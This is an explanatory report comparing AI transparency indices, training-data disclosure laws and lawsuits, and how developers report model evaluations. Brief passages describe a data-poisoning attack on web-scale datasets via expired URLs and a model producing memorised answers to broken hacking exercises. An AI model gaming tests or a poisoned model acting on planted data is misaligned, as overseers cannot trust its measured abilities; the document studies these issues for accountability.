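| Closed weights | Writer 72, Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 34.9 | 37 |

The medians point the other way. A typical open developer scored slightly lower than a typical closed one, and IBM's 95 accounts for most of the difference in means. Without IBM, the open group would average 38.8. It really consists of two groups, since IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 80.5 and the other three 29.7. (One passage in the paper by Wan and colleagues gives 82.5 and 25.3, which do not fit the published totals.)

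Releasing weights earns some points fairly directly. One indicator covers the release of the weights, and four more cover information about the model, such as its size and architecture, which a developer has little reason to hide once anyone can download the files. Open developers earned an average of 3.2 of those four points and closed developers 0.5. The five indicators account for 3.7 points of the 15-point gap between the means. The rest of the gap comes from indicators about things that downloading a model does not reveal, such as how much it cost to build or who uses it.

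DeepSeek and Alibaba received the same mark on 88 of the 100 indicators. Both released weights and disclosed the size of their training data, but neither earned a point for usage data, the model's impact or monitoring after release. Meta earned three of the 19 points available on those subjects.

Writer keeps its model weights closed but scored more than twice as high as the open-weight developers DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba. It earned all nine points for computing, which contributed to its score.

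The companies' scores differ more by type of customer than by whether they release weights. Wan and colleagues classed IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon as selling mainly to businesses, and those four averaged 68. The seven companies that serve both businesses and consumers averaged about 30, and the two that serve mainly consumers averaged 22.5. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a product on a model takes on some of its risks, and so asks more about data and safeguards than an ordinary user would. Amazon's score of 39 is a reason not to rely too heavily on this explanation. All four business suppliers also wrote their own FMTI reports, which would have raised their scores regardless of who their customers were.

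### How openness indices grade a release

Several organisations grade openness itself, by which parts of a model a developer has released. The European Open Source AI Index, based at Radboud University in the Netherlands, is one of the most detailed. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) trace it to Opening Up ChatGPT, a table they launched in July 2023 that soon covered more than 50 models. They designed the new index partly for people who want specific guidance, such as which models suit a classroom.

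The European index grades each component as open, partly open or closed. Some components concern whether the training data, weights and training code are available. Others cover documentation, including a scientific paper, a model card and a datasheet describing the data, and the rest cover how people can get the model and under what licence. The index separates the base model from the version that people use, because a developer may be open about one and not the other.

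The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework sorts models into three classes. For the lowest class, Open Model, a developer must release the weights, architecture and basic documentation. Open Tooling also requires the code for training, running and testing the model. Open Science adds the training data and a research paper. The components must also have licences that let others freely reuse them.

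The framework comes with an online form, the Model Openness Tool. A developer enters which components it has released and under which licences, and the tool assigns the class. Developers are scoring themselves, so the tool has the same weakness as the conference checklists. But its questions are mostly about public files, so anyone who doubts an answer can try to download the files.

The Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative published in October 2024, is a pass-or-fail standard. For a system to qualify, its developer must release the weights and the complete code for training and running it, on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share them. The developer must also describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but need not publish the data.

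That last concession is the main point of dispute. The makers of the European Open Source AI Index argue that open-source generative AI must include full access to the sources of its training data. A researcher can't use a description to check whether a particular book is in the data, or to repeat the training. But requiring developers to publish everything would exclude models trained on medical records or other material that they may use but not redistribute. The *AI Openness Report* (2026) from OpenUK, a British body that promotes open technology, found that the definition had not gained support and that grading each component separately was probably better. It also reported that people had begun to say "open weight" where they used to say "open source".

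### Their verdicts on models that the FMTI scored

According to Wan and colleagues, IBM was the only company in the FMTI to release code with which others could train and run its model. If that is right, the open-weight models Llama 4, Qwen 3, Jamba 1.6 and DeepSeek-R1 all fail the Open Source AI Definition and can't rise above the lowest class of the Model Openness Framework. Of the open-weight models in the index, only IBM's Granite 3.3 could do better, but its 95 points don't prove that it does. A company can earn the FMTI's points on data access and replicability without publishing the data, which the framework's Open Science class requires.

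The FMTI's top scorers do less well on the European index. The index's public list had 123 entries in August 2026 and appears to run from most to least open, although neighbouring models may be tied.

| Model family | Developer's FMTI score | Place in the European list |
|---|---|---|
| Granite (IBM) | 95 | 71 |
| Jamba (AI21 Labs) | 66 | 87 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 32 | 66 |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 31 | 86 |
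| Qwen (Alibaba) | 26 | 118 |

The FMTI and the European list both rank Alibaba last, but otherwise the two rankings have little in common. Their rank correlation is 0.5, which is almost meaningless with only five companies. DeepSeek scored 63 points below IBM in the FMTI but is slightly ahead of it in the European list. AI21 Labs scored more than twice as much as Meta in the FMTI, but their models are next to each other in the European list.

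Some of the difference between the indices arises because the European index lists Granite 4.0 and Jamba2, while the FMTI scored their predecessors. More of it arises from the questions, since the European index has several about data but none about usage policies. AI21 Labs earned every FMTI point for its policy on model behaviour and for protections against misuse, but none for the properties of its training data. Writer's Palmyra X5 isn't in the European index.

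Research models lead that list. BLOOM-Z, which the EleutherAI critics thought should have a much higher FMTI score, is third, after models from a Chinese university and a Swiss public research initiative. No company's flagship model from the 2025 FMTI is in the top half.

Another index, from Artificial Analysis (2025), scores a model's availability separately from its transparency, so a model can get the top mark on one part of openness and the bottom mark on another. In the draft specification, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an example of the highest mark for availability, because anyone can use its weights without meaningful restrictions. It is also an example of a zero for pre-training data, as is GPT-5, whose weights OpenAI has never released.

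### Claims of openness that releases do not bear out

Companies have a reason to use the word "open" loosely, because it attracts customers and goodwill. Critics call this loose use open-washing. They usually object that a company releases downloadable weights under a licence with restrictions and calls the result open source. According to OpenUK, accusations of open-washing against Meta over Llama 2 reached the mainstream press.

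Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss privacy company Proton, is a more extreme case. Proton presented it as open, but in August 2025 the European Open Source AI Index called it "the least open 'open' AI assistant". A year later Lumo was still last in the list, and Proton had not disclosed which base model it used.

Such criticism can change how a company describes its products. The European Open Source AI Index team says it got Mistral to replace "open source" with the more precise "open weights", though this is the team's own account of its influence. The change made Mistral's description more accurate but did not make its models more open. When Mistral released the weights of Large 3 in December 2025, the team still judged it "lightweight on openness".

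A developer that overstates its openness may still be more open than most. In May 2025 the European Open Source AI Index found that OpenGPT-X, a German project, had fallen short of its claims about how open its Teuken models were. Teuken was 23rd in the August 2026 list, more than 40 places above DeepSeek R1.

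## What checklists capture and miss about training data

In the 2025 FMTI, AI21 Labs earned 11 of the 12 points for disclosing how it acquired its training data, and none of the five for disclosing the data's size and makeup. Twenty of the 100 indicators concern training data, in three groups:

| Group | Indicators | What a company must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | 12 | How it obtains data in general (1 indicator), and details of public datasets (1), web crawling (1), data from users (2), licensed data (2), data that people create for the model (3) and synthetic data (2) |
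| Processing | 3 | What it did to the data before training, why, and how |
| Properties | 5 | The data's size, its languages, the subjects it covers, whether any third party has direct access to it, and enough detail for an outsider to reproduce it |

A company must name its five largest sources by volume for each of five kinds of data: public datasets, data from its own users, licensed data, data that people create for the model, and synthetic data (text, images or other material that an AI model generated). Further indicators cover how users learn that the company trains on their data, how it compensates licensors, what it tells its data workers and what it pays them, and why it generated synthetic data.

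To earn the point for web crawling, by contrast, a company has to name its crawler (the program that copies web pages) and the protocol that websites can use to block the crawler. It doesn't have to name the websites it crawls. Wan and colleagues note that almost all models train on public data from existing datasets or crawls, so these unnamed websites may be a company's largest source of data.

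### What companies disclosed

On average, companies earned 31% of the acquisition points and 15% of the properties points.

| Company | Acquisition (of 12) | Properties (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12 | 5 |
| AI21 Labs | 11 | 0 |
| Writer | 7 | 2 |
| Meta | 4 | 1 |
| Google | 4 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 1 |
| Amazon | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0 | 0 |

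Without IBM, the averages would fall to 25% and 8%. The 13 companies earned only ten points between them for properties, and eight earned none. Five of the ten points were for the size of the data. IBM and Writer earned the remaining five, so the other 11 companies gave no adequate breakdown of the languages or subjects in their data.

IBM earned all three points for processing, and Anthropic earned none. DeepSeek must have earned at least two because, given its other upstream marks, it could not have reached its total of 11 with fewer.

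Only IBM named its licensed sources. Wan and colleagues point out that journalists had reported widely on AI companies' licensing deals, so some of what the other companies withheld was already public.

In Stanford CRFM's report on Anthropic, the company earned the point for disclosing how it obtains data in general. The markers relied on the Claude 4 system card, which lists "a proprietary mix of publicly available information on the Internet as of March 2025", non-public data from third parties, data from labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data that Anthropic generated itself. The report names no licensed sources, and Anthropic earned no point on the indicator for licensed data.

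The two answers are closer in value than their marks suggest. The first lists five ways of getting data but doesn't identify any data obtained through them. A newspaper publisher who read it would learn that Anthropic gets data from third parties, but not whether her newspaper was one of them.

### What a point can leave unknown

None of the 20 indicators covers whether a company had the right to copy the material it used. The 2023 and 2024 editions had indicators on the copyright status and licence of the training data, and on whether the data contained personal information. The 2025 edition dropped those but added others on how companies pay for licensed data.

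A dataset can also be publicly available because somebody pirated it. Books3 was a collection of nearly 200,000 copyrighted books that anyone could once download. By the FMTI's standard, a company that truthfully listed Books3 among its five largest public datasets would be as transparent as one that listed Wikipedia.

The indicators also don't establish consent. A company can earn the point on user data by explaining how it tells people that it trains on what they type, whether or not they agreed. It can earn the crawling point by naming an opt-out protocol, but the scorer can't see whether the crawler obeys it. Even if it does, pages from a website that blocks the crawler may still be in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use.

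The limit of five sources creates another gap, because a small source can matter more than a large one. Assuming 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per book, Books3 would come to about 20 billion tokens, a little over 0.1% of a training set of 15 trillion. A company that used five bigger public datasets could easily omit Books3 from its list, and could omit a collection of medical records or private messages for the same reason.

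Even a full list of sources would not reveal every problem in the training data. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, give the example of a widely used image dataset in which researchers found child sexual abuse material. The public knows about the material only because outsiders could inspect the dataset itself, since its name would not have revealed it.

A model can also inherit data from another model. Suppose a developer called Harrow AI uses a Mistral model to write practice questions for its own model. Harrow can earn both points on synthetic data by naming the Mistral model and explaining what the questions are for. But Mistral earned no points for its training data, so nobody can trace the questions back any further. If the Mistral model reproduces passages from copyrighted books, Harrow may train on them without knowing it.

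### What lawsuits revealed about books

Courts can make companies hand over internal records, so a lawsuit can show what a company left out of its public documents. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books. In his June 2025 ruling in Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup wrote that the company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries, and had later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages.

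Alsup ruled that fair use, an exception to copyright in American law, covered training a model on books and scanning books that Anthropic had bought, but not keeping pirated copies in a permanent library. The company later settled the case for $1.5 billion.

Anthropic published the system card for Claude 4 a month before the ruling. The passage that earned the FMTI point mentions neither pirate libraries nor scanned books, so nobody could have learned from it that Anthropic had collected books on this scale, or how. The passage may still be true, since a pirated book on an open website is "publicly available" in a loose sense, and the ruling doesn't establish which books went into Claude 4.

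Meta had been more open at first. In its February 2023 paper on the original Llama model, it named Books3 as a source of training data. That July, Richard Kadrey and other authors sued Meta, citing the paper as evidence that the company had used their books. Later that month, in its paper on Llama 2, Meta described the training data only as a new mix of publicly available online data.

The evidence in Kadrey v. Meta showed that, besides using Books3, Meta had downloaded books from Library Genesis, a large pirate library, and from similar collections. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Meta's training on the authors' books was fair use, largely because they had offered too little evidence that it harmed the market for their work. A year later, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*, 13 authors asked him for permission to appeal.

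Both companies had described their data so broadly that almost any source would fit, and neither had published a list that the court evidence proved false. The two lawsuits show that a company can give a true answer about how it gets data and still leave out the facts that matter most to the people whose work it copied. They can't show how common this is, particularly because authors tend to sue when they already suspect copying.

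### Errors in dataset licences

Even a company that wants to report its licences correctly may have bad information. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group led by Shayne Longpre, who also works on the FMTI, published an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets that developers use to refine language models. The researchers traced the datasets to their creators and compared the original licences with those shown on popular hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. They found that the sites omitted more than 70% of licences and had error rates above 50%. The errors often made a dataset look freer to use than its creator intended.

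These error rates are for hosting sites, not for AI companies' disclosures. But a company that copies a licence from a hosting page will repeat any mistake there, and a marker who checks the answer against the same page won't catch it. Even the correct licence may not cover everything in a dataset. Someone who compiles a dataset from other people's articles can license their own work on it, but usually not the articles.

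### The European Union's compulsory summary

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of the content used to train each new general-purpose AI model, the Act's rough equivalent of a foundation model. Developers have until August 2027 to do so for models that were already on the market then. Under Recital 107 of the Act, the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, so that it helps copyright holders and others enforce their rights while taking account of trade secrets.

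Developers have to use a six-page template. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes its three sections. One covers the developer, the model and the overall amount and type of data. Another covers sources, including public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data. The last covers how the developer respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content.

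The European Commission calls the template "a common minimal baseline" in its *Explanatory Notice* (2025). Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the template for accepting broad ranges instead of precise figures. Open Future had proposed a more demanding template, so it had reason to be disappointed, but the summaries companies have since filed support its complaint.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, shows what the template obtains from a company that had kept most of this information from the FMTI:

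| Subject | What the FMTI asks for | What Anthropic's EU summary gives |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A figure for the amount of data | More than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than 1 billion images |
| Public datasets | The five largest | Common Crawl, and unnamed datasets on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Licensed data | The five largest sources, and compensation | That it has licensed text and images |
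| Crawling | The crawler's name and opt-out protocol | ClaudeBot, which respects websites' instructions "where appropriate" |
| Crawled websites | Nothing | Types of site, and endings such as .com, .org and .net |
| User data | The five largest sources, and how users learn of it | Feedback, and chats and coding sessions from users who allow it |
| Synthetic data | The five largest sources, and their purpose | Types of model that generated it, but no names |

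The summary adds some details, such as the dates of ClaudeBot's data collection and the fact that Anthropic may train on its employees' use of internal models. But "more than 10 trillion tokens" is the template's highest range for text. It would cover both DeepSeek's V3, with 14.8 trillion tokens, and Alibaba's Qwen 3, which used more than twice as many, about 36 trillion.

Anthropic answered all of the template's questions about licensed data. The template only requires a developer to state whether it has licensing agreements and whether they cover text, images or something else. The FMTI is stricter because it also covers who the licensors are and the terms of payment.

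The template is stricter about crawling. It requires developers to list the websites from which they took the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Anthropic instead named types of site, such as maths and document-sharing sites, and listed domain endings that cover a large part of the web.

Under "other sources", Anthropic disclosed that part of the data came from "acquired physical texts". A reader who knows about the Bartz case will probably think of the scanned books, but the summary doesn't identify the texts or indicate whether there were a thousand or several million.

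### How good the summaries are

Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which tracks and grades the summaries. With Gahntz, of Mozilla, they divided the template into 242 items. They mark each item 0, 0.5 or 1, give important items more weight, and combine the marks into grades for transparency and usefulness. Transparency covers whether the summary is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness covers whether people can find it and understand it well enough to act on it.

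In January 2026, the AI Accountability Lab found only four training data summaries, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one. It found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By 7 August, five days after the European Commission's enforcement powers took effect, the Lab had found 39. By early December, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, of which the Lab had graded 64.

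Enforcement may well have helped raise the count. In late August the Commission sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries or joined informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. But the count would have risen anyway, because the companies released new models during those months and the Lab kept searching.

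Nine of the 13 companies in the 2025 FMTI have at least one graded summary:

| Company | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | V4 | D+ | D+ |
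| Midjourney | Image and video models | D | D+ |

The law has led companies that gave the FMTI no information to disclose at least some. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned no points for acquisition or properties in 2025, and all three have now filed summaries. But none of the nine companies has a transparency grade above C+ for any model.

The Lab found no summaries for recent models from IBM and Writer, the two highest scorers in the FMTI. The Lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and at least one entry is doubtful. Writer's Palmyra X5 was already the company's flagship in May 2025, so its summary may not be due until August 2027. But the list also includes several newer models, such as Palmyra X6 and IBM's Granite 4.2. Unless the Lab has overlooked their summaries, a company can score very well on a voluntary checklist and still fail to complete a compulsory one.

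Small and publicly funded developers have scored best. Pleias, a French company, got A+ for both transparency and usefulness, and the Swiss AI Initiative got an A and an A+ for its Apertus models. Blankvoort and colleagues argue in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that if small teams can manage this, well-funded companies can too.

That is a fair point about the work involved, but a team that plans from the start to publish its sources can choose data that is safe to publish. A company that once acquired seven million pirated books has more to explain. Nvidia is a better comparison for the large companies. It declined to take part in the 2025 FMTI, yet its Nemotron 3 models got a B for transparency, a higher grade than any company in that edition received.

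Developers most often leave out details that a rights holder would need. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here!* (2026) reports that most developers named Common Crawl but not which version they used. Common Crawl is released in dated versions, so nobody can check whether a particular page was included without knowing which version was used. At that time, no developer had named the websites it crawled, and no summary mentioned any of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training.

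The wording could also be evasive. Microsoft said that it "may use" a method of filtering illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. The Lab had trouble finding some summaries, including OpenAI's, which was on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with its model documents.

The grades have weaknesses too. One person marks each summary and a second checks the marks, whereas the FMTI's two markers work independently. The graders also drop questions that don't apply. Bria AI, which says it trained its image model only on licensed data, had few questions to answer and got an A for usefulness.

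AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's section on private data 100% for correctness and 0% for clarity. The graders could not see Anthropic's contracts, so the 100% can mean only that they found nothing visibly wrong. A precise list of datasets could get a better grade than a vague one even if only the vague one were true.

A good grade may also cover only part of a model's data. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, a developer that significantly modifies an existing model reports only the data it added. SpeakLeash, an open collaboration, got a B+ for transparency for Bielik, which it built by further training a Mistral model. Bielik's summary describes Polish and EU legal texts in some detail, but a reader would have to ask Mistral about the data behind the original model.

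### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must include the sources or owners of the data. It must also state whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, a disclosure that no 2025 FMTI indicator requires.

The training data summary required by California law doesn't have to identify individual works. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its Grok models on one of her drawings. A summary may tell her which dataset to check and when the company collected it, but the law doesn't expressly entitle her to a searchable list.

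xAI sued to block the law days before it took effect. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, the company argues that the law violates its right to free speech by forcing it to speak, that disclosing its trade secrets would amount to destroying its property, and that the law is too vague to be constitutional.

A federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, and xAI appealed. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November.

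The outcome depends largely on how strictly the court tests the law against the right to free speech. The lower court applied an intermediate test, under which the state needs a valid interest in the information. Weld (2026) reported in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* that California says the law serves an important interest in informing the public. xAI wants the strictest test, which few disclosure laws would be likely to survive. It also argued in the lower court that consumers don't care about training data.

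xAI's argument about trade secrets is hard to reconcile with the training data summaries it has published in Europe for Grok 4.5 and a voice model. The summaries show that the company can describe its data in general terms when a law requires it. They don't prove that complying with AB 2013 would do xAI no harm, because the two laws require different disclosures.

Whitmer and Rashkovich compare AB 2013 to a rule that food must carry a list of ingredients. They are not neutral, since Rashkovich works for an organisation that filed a brief against xAI. They also assume that the summaries will be specific enough to use. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which Klyman and Bommasani of the FMTI helped to write, makes a similar comparison with nutrition labels. It finds that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on what makes a disclosure effective. An ingredient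 list helps someone with a nut allergy because it names the nuts, but Anthropic's ".com, .org, and .net" would not help a website owner in the same way because it names no individual sites.

### Why companies keep quiet

Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. Meta's experience supports this, since authors used its own paper against it. The fear is reasonable from a company's point of view, but it is a weak justification for secrecy, because secrecy disadvantages people who may have valid claims. Secrecy also did not prevent Anthropic from having to reach a $1.5 billion settlement.

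The risk of lawsuits doesn't explain everything that companies withhold. By the FMTI's standard, eight companies disclosed neither the number of tokens in their training data nor the proportion of text in each language, although these figures don't reveal whose work is in the data.

Companies also describe their data as a trade secret. This argument is most convincing for the mix of sources and the filtering methods, because a competitor could copy what had taken months of experiments to find. It is much less convincing for the working conditions of data workers, or for the name of a crawler, which website owners can see in their server logs. Licensing deals fall in between, because a competitor might gain from knowing the price, but the existence of a deal is often already public.

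IBM earned all 20 points for data and still sells its models, so disclosure is possible, but it may be riskier for other companies. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may reward disclosure, and its flagship model doesn't compete with the most capable ones. OpenAI or Google could give more away to rivals and attract more lawsuits by disclosing the same information. AI21 Labs and Writer, which along with IBM disclosed the most about acquiring data, also supply businesses, so these three examples don't show how disclosure would affect a company with a leading consumer product.

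A third possible reason is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material where a developer will collect it, to make the model misbehave. Some public image datasets are lists of web addresses, and Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023) that some of those addresses had expired. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough of them to control 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets.

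That attack depended on knowing the exact addresses, which gives developers a good reason not to publish a complete list of the pages they will collect next. It is a poor reason to withhold the five largest sources, since any attacker can already assume that a developer uses Common Crawl, and it does not justify withholding the size of a finished training set or the pay of the people who worked on it. A company could let a trusted outsider inspect even the exact contents without publishing them, and the FMTI has an indicator for that kind of access.

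## What checklists capture and miss about model evaluation

IBM missed only five points in the 2025 FMTI, and two of them concerned evaluation. It did not disclose how many of its test questions had also appeared in its training data, or publish what outsiders would need to repeat its tests of safety measures. No other company earned either point.

Fourteen of the 100 indicators concern what a model can do, what harm it might cause, and what its developer has done to prevent that harm. Most of the evidence on these subjects comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

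### From a list to a test that others can repeat

On each subject, Wan and colleagues gave separate points for listing the capabilities, risks or mitigations (safety measures), for publishing test results, and for letting outsiders repeat the tests. This is how many of the 13 companies earned each point:

| What the company discloses | Capabilities | Risks | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list | 7 | 9 | 8 |
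| Results of its tests | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the tests | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Companies readily publish capability results because high scores help sell a model, and only Midjourney published none. Risk results don't have the same commercial value, and Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing them could expose a company to lawsuits from people the model later harms. Nine companies listed the risks they had considered, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out.

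Similarly, eight companies listed their mitigations, but only five matched them to particular risks, and only three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published evidence of how well they work. A customer of one of the other companies may know that the developer trained its model to refuse requests for help with weapons, but not how often the model refuses.

The fewest companies disclosed enough for outsiders to repeat their tests. AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts for their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. Small choices, such as how the tester words the prompt or how long the model may reason before answering, can change a score. Suppose a company reports 82% on a mathematics test and an outsider gets 74%. Without the company's prompts, the outsider can't tell whether the company made a mistake or asked the questions differently.

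An outsider who repeats a company's test exactly also repeats its flaws. If the model saw the questions during training, the outsider will get the same inflated score as the company.

### When the test is in the training data

Train-test overlap is the share of an evaluation's questions that also appeared in the model's training data. Suppose the hypothetical company Harrow AI tests its model on 200 questions, 50 of which were in the training data:

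| Questions | Number | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 50 | 48 | 96% |
| New to the model | 150 | 90 | 60% |
| All | 200 | 138 | 69% |

Harrow publishes the 69% score, but a customer with new questions should expect closer to 60%. A rival model that had seen none of the test questions and scored 65% would rank below Harrow's, even though it would do better on new questions.

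If o is the overlap, s the score on questions the model has seen and u its score on the others, the inflation is

o × (s − u) = 0.25 × (0.96 − 0.60) = 0.09

or nine percentage points. The formula also shows that overlap does not always inflate a score. If Harrow's model had scored 60% on both groups of questions, the overlap would have made no difference. A reader therefore needs the two separate scores as well as the overlap, and even then the old questions may simply have been easier.

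Overlap between training and test data can arise without any intention to cheat. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways this happens. Many tests are on public websites that developers' crawlers copy, and others draw on public text such as Wikipedia. A company may also store the questions that testers type into its model and later train on them.

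One of their examples involves GPT-4 and programming problems from Codeforces, a competition website. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI claimed that there was no contamination, but GPT-4 solved all ten of a set of problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Ten problems is a small sample, and the newer ones may have been harder, but difficulty alone is unlikely to explain a drop from all to none. In another example, the research organisation Transluce found that Claude 3.5 had "solved" broken hacking exercises by producing memorised answers.

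Zhang and colleagues looked at 30 developers' flagship language models and found that nine came with enough information for outsiders to judge how much the training data overlapped with the test questions. Four of the nine developers had released their training data, so anyone could measure the overlap. The other five had published an analysis of the overlap or explained how they removed test questions from the data. The remaining 21 developers, including Google, Anthropic and IBM, had published scores on public tests without adequate information about overlap.

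Even the nine passes call for some caution, because Zhang and colleagues did not judge whether the developers' methods were good. GPT-4 was their main example of a misleading result, but it passed because OpenAI had published an analysis.

A year later, none of the 13 companies in the FMTI earned the point for overlap, though Alibaba, Meta, OpenAI and Writer had all passed in the earlier count with older models. The practice had not spread, but these four companies did not necessarily become more secretive, because the researchers may have set a higher threshold in 2025.

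Part of the difficulty is that developers have no standard way to measure overlap. They usually search the training data for strings of consecutive words from the test. This can produce false alarms, since a textbook definition of a prime number will appear in the training data whether or not the test does. It also misses translated or paraphrased questions. Developers must also decide whether to search only the original training text or include the data they later used to refine the model. Zhang and colleagues tried to persuade developers to use the same tests and software. Meta, Cohere and Writer showed interest, but few others had a reason to join.

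Outsiders who can't see the training data can look for signs of memorisation, for example by giving a model the start of a test question and checking whether it completes the question word for word. But a developer can train its model not to do this, so a clean result proves little. Testers can also keep their questions secret, but readers then have to trust whoever holds them. Another option is to write new questions, though these stay new only until a later model trains on them.

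### Which results the company leaves out

A company can also inflate a score by testing many times and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site let a small group of developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period the researchers studied.

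Choosing the best of several scores raises the published figure even if no version is better than the others. A die rolled once gives 3.5 on average, while the highest of ten rolls averages about 5.8. In the researchers' simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest Arena score by about 100 points. On the site's scale, a lead of that size means voters should prefer the model about 64% of the time. The researchers also entered several private versions on the real site and confirmed that a developer can gain this way even when its versions are identical or nearly identical.

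No FMTI indicator covers how many versions a company tested or how many results it left out. A company that published the best of ten scores would earn the same point for capability results as one that published its only score.

On tests of dangerous abilities, developers may be tempted to report low scores rather than high ones, because a low score makes the model look safer. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warn about reports that give results only for versions with safeguards switched on. A model with safeguards may score low because it refuses to answer a question about making a virus more dangerous, but anyone who gets around the safeguards will have a more capable model than the report suggests.

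### What a fuller report would contain

A low score on a dangerous task is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to draw out what the model can do, a process called elicitation. Without details of the elicitation, a reader can't tell whether the model failed because it lacked the knowledge, because the prompt was poor, or because it lacked tools that a determined attacker would give it.

McCaslin and colleagues' standard, STREAM, has 28 criteria for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. They cover much of what a simple yes leaves out:

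| What the reader needs to know | What the company should report |
|---|---|
| How hard the testers tried | The elicitation methods, in detail |
| Which model they tested | The exact version, and which safeguards were active |
| How stable the score is | The number of runs and the margin of uncertainty |
| What the score means | How human experts did, and what score would indicate a dangerous ability |
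| How firm the conclusion is | What evidence would have changed it, how long staff had to interpret the results, and any notable disagreements |

Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a company leave them out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body.

STREAM rates how well a company describes a test, not how good the test is. A company could meet every criterion by fully describing a poor test, although readers would then have a much better chance of noticing its flaws.

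*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives to each other, so at most 23 applied to any test. On its best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, and Anthropic met 11 of 23. Google met no more than 5 of 19 on any test.

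OpenAI and Anthropic both earned the FMTI point for publishing risk results, so a company can earn that point and still leave out about half of what STREAM requires. Google did not earn it, possibly because the FMTI requires companies to publish their results at release. Google's report came out in late June 2025, when Gemini 2.5 had already been its flagship model for at least a month.

Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but none met any of the other seven. No report included an example question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic, for example, reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the questions required a model to recall facts or to plan the steps of an attack. One example question, with dangerous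 details removed, would have helped.

The choice of question format can also hide a change in ability. OpenAI gave its models a test on troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures and had them pick one correct answer to each question. In its published results, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no more capable in this area. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

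Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that the new model was better but not whether it was capable enough to be a concern. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison favors Gemini on the virology test because the experts took the harder version.

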